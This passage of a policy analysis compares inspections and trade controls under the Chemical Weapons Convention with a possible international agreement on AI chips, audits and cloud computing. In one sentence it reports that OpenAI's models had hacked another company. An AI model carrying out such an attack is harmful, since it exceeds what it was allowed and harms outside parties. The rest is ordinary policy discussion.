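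| Public pressure | Anger over Vietnam | Fear of cyberattacks and job losses | Complaints about electricity bills |
| Rivalry with China | Minor | Central | Strong outside the United States and China |

The small number of developers makes an agreement easier to reach, but each would be inspected much more often than a chemical company. A chemical company could support inspections knowing that it might go decades without one. If an inspectorate made 100 visits a year and chose sites mainly by their number of chips, a developer with a million chips at ten sites could expect about 21 visits a year, or one every two and a half weeks.

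Because of rivalry with China, AI developers would fiercely resist inspections that applied only to American companies, but might welcome the same inspections if they applied to Chinese companies too. Western chemical companies had a similar but weaker interest in having their competitors inspected when they asked for inspections of ordinary plants in every country. Inspecting both countries, however, might allow Chinese inspectors to visit American AI sites. The Office of Technology Assessment was not very worried about inspectors from rival countries, because spies had many other ways to steal a chemical company's secrets. An AI developer has more reason to worry if an expert could memorize its methods in an afternoon.

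Customers expect cloud providers not to look at their workloads, let alone show them to foreign inspectors. A provider that opened its job logs to inspection could lose business to one in a country outside the agreement. Chip counts and electricity readings would reveal much less about customers, so providers should be more willing to share them.

Providers are also used to outside scrutiny. Many pay accountants for a standard security report, called SOC 2, that they can show to all their customers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors can inspect the premises of cloud providers that banks depend on, and in November 2025 they named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among these providers. The inspections cover security and reliability rather than what customers compute, but they show that a large provider can admit government inspectors and keep its customers.

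### What AI companies have accepted and opposed

Developers have mostly accepted outside testing when they could set the terms, as Anthropic did with METR. The US government has largely accepted this. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of the most advanced models before release, but the review is voluntary, according to PPC Land. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press).

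Companies have been much less keen on compulsory audits. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required yearly outside audits, and the governor vetoed it. A draft of its successor, SB 53, also included audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI supported a stricter version only after its models had hacked another company, which suggests that a serious incident can change a developer's position quickly.

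In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter generally expects them to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

Many companies also dislike having to follow a different law in each state. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with federal testers should get relief from state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an order against differing state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

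### The White House accord

Fourteen months after Meta refused to sign the European code, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted an accord that provides for outside auditors. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign, although they attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Their not signing doesn't show how they would react to inspections of their data centers, because the accord is about models.

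The voluntary White House AI safety accord is one page long and has no penalties. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its four parts: internal controls on models, a team to manage those controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The six companies already did several of these things. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The chemical industry had also wanted to look responsible and to have a say in the rules.

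On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

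The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for having minimum standards the auditor could check. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The administration has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the pledges are still voluntary.

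### Hired auditors and international inspectors

| | Auditor under the accord | CWC-style inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by | The company | The inspectorate |
| Paid by | The company | Member governments |
| Checks | The company's own safety controls | Declarations and treaty limits |
| Reports to | The company's board | The inspectorate and the host government |
| If the company refuses access | The auditor can complain or resign | The host government has to answer for it |

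Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or keep the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but the criticism is fair.

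Even under better rules on independence, an auditor's job would differ from a treaty inspector's. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer's controls work well while the developer was doing a training run that a treaty banned. Neither the Chinese nor the American government would have much reason to trust an auditor picked by a company from the other country.

A hired auditor may learn more than an inspector, because companies can show more to someone they have chosen and put under contract, as METR's access to Anthropic suggests. An agreement could use both. Auditors would examine the models, while inspectors would count the chips and check the auditors' work.

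Accounting offers a precedent for that last task. The energy company Enron had paid its auditor large consulting fees as well, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. China kept the board's inspectors away from Chinese audit firms for years, and gave them full access in 2022 only after a new American law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from US stock exchanges.

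### Reasons to expect a yes or a no

The best reason to expect developers to accept inspections is that each worries about what the others are doing. A company that would like to spend longer on safety may feel unable to, because a competitor could overtake it. Inspections would let it slow down with some confidence that its competitors were following the same rules. No company can arrange that assurance alone, least of all with competitors in China. Inspections would also cost little compared with what developers spend on chips, and six large companies have now accepted the principle that outsiders should check their work.

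The case against is that AI companies lack the chemical industry's first reason for supporting a ban, which was that its members no longer made the weapons. AI developers make the most capable models and want to sell those most of all. An agreement that limited training would cost them far more than the visits would. Their secrets are also worth more than a chemical company's and are easier to steal. The drug industry had similar worries and fought even infrequent visits. On this view, the White House accord is very weak evidence that AI companies would accept inspection, because they wrote it, choose the auditors and can withdraw.

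The case that AI companies would reject inspection is more convincing for an agreement that caps training, at least until an accident or a treaty with China changes what developers expect from their competitors. If an agreement only checked declared chips and training runs, developers would probably complain but accept it, especially if the alternative were a separate set of rules in each of several countries. Cloud providers would probably accept chip counts before developers accepted checks on training, but would object more strongly to sharing job logs.

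Governments wouldn't need every company's consent. But a treaty that most AI companies opposed would have a poor chance in Washington, because the US administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Terms that could change the answer

AI companies would probably care most about being treated the same as their competitors. The CWC gives every member the same inspection duties, whether or not it ever had chemical weapons. An AI agreement could go further and begin inspections only once both the United States and China had joined, with the same number of visits per chip in each country. No American company would then face inspection while its Chinese competitors were exempt.

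Companies would also want a limit on the number of visits. The CWC's limit of two a year per site would not do much to help a developer with ten large sites. It would be better to separate visits that need senior staff from those that don't. Of that developer's 21 visits a year, four could be full reviews of its central records, and the other 17 could be short chip counts hosted by a few technicians. Inspectors would need an exception to the limit for sites with unexplained chip-hours. Otherwise, a company could use up its visits for the year and then start a secret run.

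A single inspection would appeal to companies that face separate demands from Brussels, California and New York. Regulators could agree to accept the inspectorate's chip counts and compute accounts instead of collecting their own. This would save companies less work than it seems, because most current laws concern safety practices rather than compute. The public would be worse off if governments gave up strong safety rules in exchange for a weak inspection.

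Chemical companies wanted to keep OPCW inspections separate from other inspections, and the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro advised them not to let environmental or workplace-safety officials accompany the OPCW team. AI developers would have a similar worry about copyright, since an inspector checking a training run might find many pirated books in the data. An agreement could bar inspectors from passing on unrelated findings unless lives were at risk. Writers would understandably object, but without such a rule developers would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from their training data.

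For cloud providers, timing could matter as much as the rules. If all the large providers added the same inspection clause to their contracts on the same day, a customer who disliked it would have few other providers to switch to.

Governments could start practice inspections before they agree on any of this, as they did for chemicals. A developer and a cloud provider could each volunteer a site with 1,000 chips for a week. If a visit stopped all of a site's chips for a full day, the lost computing would be worth $48,000.

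## Trade restrictions on countries outside the agreement

Practice inspections may win over companies in countries that are ready to sign, but they do nothing to persuade countries that aren't. The CWC gives those countries a commercial reason to join by limiting their trade in the chemicals on its Schedules.

### The CWC's trade rules

Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to a non-party. When one member ships them to another, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance, and the recipient can't pass the chemicals on to a third country.

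The treaty allowed members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties for three years under end-use certificates. Since 29 April 2000, it has banned members from selling these chemicals to non-parties or buying from them. An OPCW chapter on trade rules lists exceptions for some weak mixtures and for consumer goods packaged for retail sale, such as ballpoint pens with thiodiglycol in their ink.

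Members can still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties. The importing country must first certify the type and amount of the chemical, its end use, and the names and addresses of the end users. It must also promise that nobody will re-export the chemical or use it for a prohibited purpose. The treaty required members to consider stricter rules after five years, but they never agreed on a ban.

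Members promise a country that joins that they won't keep restrictions that hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. Staying out also limits a country's trade more as others join. The treaty took effect with 87 members, so a non-member could trade with about half the world's countries. Now that there are 193 members, a non-member that wants thiodiglycol has to make it or find a member willing to break the rules.

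### Whether the pressure worked

The best evidence that the trade restrictions had an effect comes from the American chemical industry, which used the threat of lost exports to lobby the Senate in 1997. But its trade association had backed a ban since 1978, so the restrictions strengthened its argument without changing its position. The Senate voted five days before the treaty took effect, and senators had other reasons to meet that deadline, such as securing the United States a say in setting up the OPCW.

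It is harder to show that the trade restrictions persuaded governments elsewhere to join. The OPCW chapter, written by the organisation's own staff, credits the restrictions with encouraging countries to join but gives no example. The dates of joining are weak evidence. Kazakhstan, Colombia and Malaysia all ratified in the six weeks before the Schedule 2 ban began, but countries had been joining at more than one a month since 1997, so about two would probably have joined in those weeks anyway.

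Many later members had little chemical industry, so they had little trade to lose and few duties to take on. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Four countries are still outside. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel joins the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea already faces much heavier sanctions, and South Sudan has hardly any chemical industry. Israel, which has a substantial chemical industry, signed in 1993 but still has not ratified after more than 26 years of the Schedule 2 ban.

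Trade restrictions probably helped persuade governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention if they had chemical exports to protect and no strong reason to refuse. The restrictions don't seem to have persuaded any government that saw staying out as a matter of national security, and some governments would see staying out of an AI agreement that way.

### Taiwan, which can't join

Taiwan has a large chemical industry, but only states can join the CWC, and China and most other members don't recognize Taiwan as one. The trade rules therefore penalize Taiwan for being outside the convention even though it cannot join.

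The American Institute in Taiwan's *CWC-RESTRICTED CHEMICALS IN TAIWAN* (2007), a leaked secret cable from the de facto US embassy, reports that China had as a result become Taiwan's only acknowledged foreign source of Schedule 2 chemicals. Taiwanese factories needed these chemicals to make semiconductors and other electronics. The amounts were small, about $5 million worth in nearly three years. China called the shipments "internal transfers" and therefore saw no violation.

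China also supplied about half of Taiwan's imports of Schedule 3 chemicals. Other members required a certificate from Taiwan's government, while China accepted one from a private trade association, which was much easier to get. The rule was meant to put pressure on non-parties, but it also gave China an advantage over suppliers that applied it more strictly.

The American Institute in Taiwan reported in a cable that it saw no sign of a chemical weapons program, but no outside inspector could check this. Taiwanese officials were receptive to inspections by Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, but ruled out any involving Chinese officials. The cable reflects one government's view and is almost 20 years old, so the trade may have changed since.

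The same gap would matter far more for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If an AI agreement copied the Schedule 2 rule and banned purchases from non-parties, its members would lose their main supplier. If it exempted Taiwan, inspectors would have no right to the factory records that show how many chips exist and who first bought them. China could also revive its argument about internal transfers to leave chips shipped from Taiwan to the mainland out of the import figures.

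Nuclear inspections offer one solution. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the United Nations recognized Beijing in 1971, but the agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. The World Trade Organization offers another, having admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI agreement could use either model, with inspectors from countries that Taiwan accepts. China would have to tolerate the arrangement, and according to the 2007 cable, China wanted Taiwan to accept the "one China" principle first. Negotiators should settle the arrangement before they set a date for any trade ban.

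### Rules for chips, machines and cloud access

An AI agreement would need rules for at least three kinds of trade. The table shows how these rules might work, using the chip and chip-hour thresholds suggested for registering clusters and major customers.

| What a non-member wants to buy | Closest CWC rule | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines for making advanced chips, spare parts and servicing | Schedule 1 | No sales |
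| More than 16 H100s or equivalent chips for one end user | Schedule 2 | No sales after six months |
| 16 or fewer | Schedule 3 | End-use certificate with serial numbers |
| More than 700,000 chip-hours of cloud computing in three months | Schedule 2 | No service after six months |
| Less cloud computing than that | Schedule 3 | Checks on identity and ownership |

The machines belong in the strictest row because few companies make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines also need regular servicing, so the supplier keeps some influence after delivery. Chips can work for years without help from their maker, so even after a ban, a non-member could keep using the chips it already had.

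The CWC gave three years' notice before its 2000 ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. In 2007, Taiwanese officials told the Americans that most of the island's Schedule 2 stocks dated from before the ban. With three years' notice of chip restrictions, a government could buy enough chips to ignore an AI agreement for several more years, so the notice period should be shorter. Even six months would give a rich country enough time to place a large order, so sellers should have to report big orders from non-members as soon as the agreement is signed.

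### Why cloud access is harder to control

Customs officers can open a crate of chips at the border and check its contents against an invoice, but a cloud customer sends only data. A company from a non-member country could rent chips through a subsidiary in a member country and finish a large training run within days. The provider can cut off the customer only if it knows whom it is serving.

The provider would have to check who owns each large customer and add up the computing that related companies use across all the provider's sites. It would also have to repeat these checks during the contract, because a customer can change owners or start renting to someone else. Checking where the user logs in would help little, since an engineer in a non-member country can easily connect through a computer elsewhere.

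The United States introduced a rule of this kind on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips for use in data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance".

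This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of capacity, 750 H100s would take more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centers that work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings on the same network.

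The rule depends on what the exporter or data center knows, so a developer could still escape it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. To apply this exemption, a data center has to know what its customer is running, and a customer training a language model would have a strong incentive to describe the model as a recommender.

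Other American measures require less. Under license conditions published in January, the buyer of advanced chips must screen out unauthorized remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026). According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

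### Nvidia's smuggled chips

Smugglers also evade controls on physical shipments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips to China, and he blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggler might be "our customers' customers' customer".

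Much of the dispute concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported Huang's account of Nvidia's attempts to check on the chips, which arrived inside computers that often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia eventually suspected that Megaspeed was reluctant to have every box checked, and stopped selling to it. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department are still investigating.

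The episode shows that a seller can do little after delivery. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but it couldn't make Megaspeed open the boxes. If Singapore belonged to an AI agreement, its government would have to admit inspectors, who could compare the serial numbers in the boxes with Nvidia's sales records. Even a few hundred missing servers would matter, since 400 servers with eight H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

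The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. The department could choose site audits, statements by the buyer, or a signal from the chip itself.

Such a signal works by timing the chip's replies. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km of the server, because nothing travels faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen, more than 2,000 km away, couldn't reply in time. A late reply proves much less, because the network may be slow. A computer that is still in its box can't reply, so the method would have missed Megaspeed's unopened deliveries unless the rule treated a long silence as a reason to send someone to check.

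In March, the chip industry's American trade association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound because anyone who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to replace the missing ones for the day.

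Lawmakers want the annual defense bill to include this bill and others on chip exports. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the idea on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of early December, it was unclear which of these bills the final text would include.

### How a treaty rule would differ from American controls

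American export controls on chips reach far beyond the United States, because they also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The CWC's restrictions apply to any country outside the treaty and end when it joins. The American controls instead target named countries, and they include no commitment to let China buy freely if it accepts inspections. So although they may slow China's AI companies, they give China little reason to let inspectors in.

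U.S. chip export controls also change with the administration. In January 2025, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip exports. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally withdraw it until November 2026. A government deciding whether to open its data centers to inspectors would want a firmer commitment on chip exports.

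The new rule puts pressure on third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. That pressure could make a treaty easier to enforce later, but for now each government has to satisfy Washington rather than meet a standard it helped write.

If these controls became a treaty rule, the United States would have to let American companies sell China chips for permitted uses once China had joined and passed its inspections. That would be very hard to get through Congress. Scott said at the hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Many American politicians want to keep China behind in AI whether or not it accepts inspections, and access to chips can't work as a reward for joining if members refuse to grant it.

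### Limits of trade pressure

A ban on sales to non-members works only if nearly every supplier takes part. China already makes its own AI chips, and if it stayed outside the agreement, other countries could buy from it. Slower chips would raise the cost of a prohibited run without preventing it. If a Chinese chip did a third as much work as an H100, 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 87 days, compared with 29 days for the same number of H100s. The November rule is meant to limit this supply by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in other countries, but it doesn't affect factories inside China.

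The ban would be much stronger if China joined, because China would also have to stop selling to non-members. But a single lax member could still undo much of it, as China's chemical sales to Taiwan suggest. Non-members could also download published models without importing anything. Trade pressure would therefore work best on governments that want to train their own large models but can't make the chips.

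Non-members could also retaliate. The countries that stayed out of the CWC supplied little that its members couldn't get elsewhere. But China dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States. If a treaty cut China off from chips, China could respond in a similar way, and members that depend on Chinese materials would press for exceptions. Smaller countries have less to retaliate with, so members might maintain the ban against them but not against China, the non-member that would matter most.

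Poorer countries would have a different complaint, that joining doesn't fully secure free trade. The CWC's preamble calls for free trade in chemicals, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site attributes to the wishes of many developing states. But the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly rich countries, kept coordinating its own export controls on chemicals and equipment. Iran and others protested that these controls also restricted trade with CWC members in good standing.

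Chip controls already raise the same issue. Under the November rule, exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a license because of the risk of diversion, but exports to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian cloud provider may therefore have to wait for a license to buy chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without one.

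An AI agreement could address this by guaranteeing members the right to buy chips for permitted uses, with a declaration instead of a license. But a new member might not be able to stop smugglers. According to the OPCW, only 132 of the CWC's 193 members had laws that fully covered reporting on transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals by July 2024. If the same countries had joined an AI agreement that let them buy chips immediately, any of the other 61 could have become a route for smuggling chips to non-members.

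The restrictions should therefore end once a country's export laws are in force and inspectors can count its chips, rather than when it signs. To keep that condition from shutting out poor countries, richer members would have to pay to train customs officers and set up a chip register. A country waiting to qualify could use monitored cloud computing in a member country, and the provider could cut off access if the computing went to someone else.
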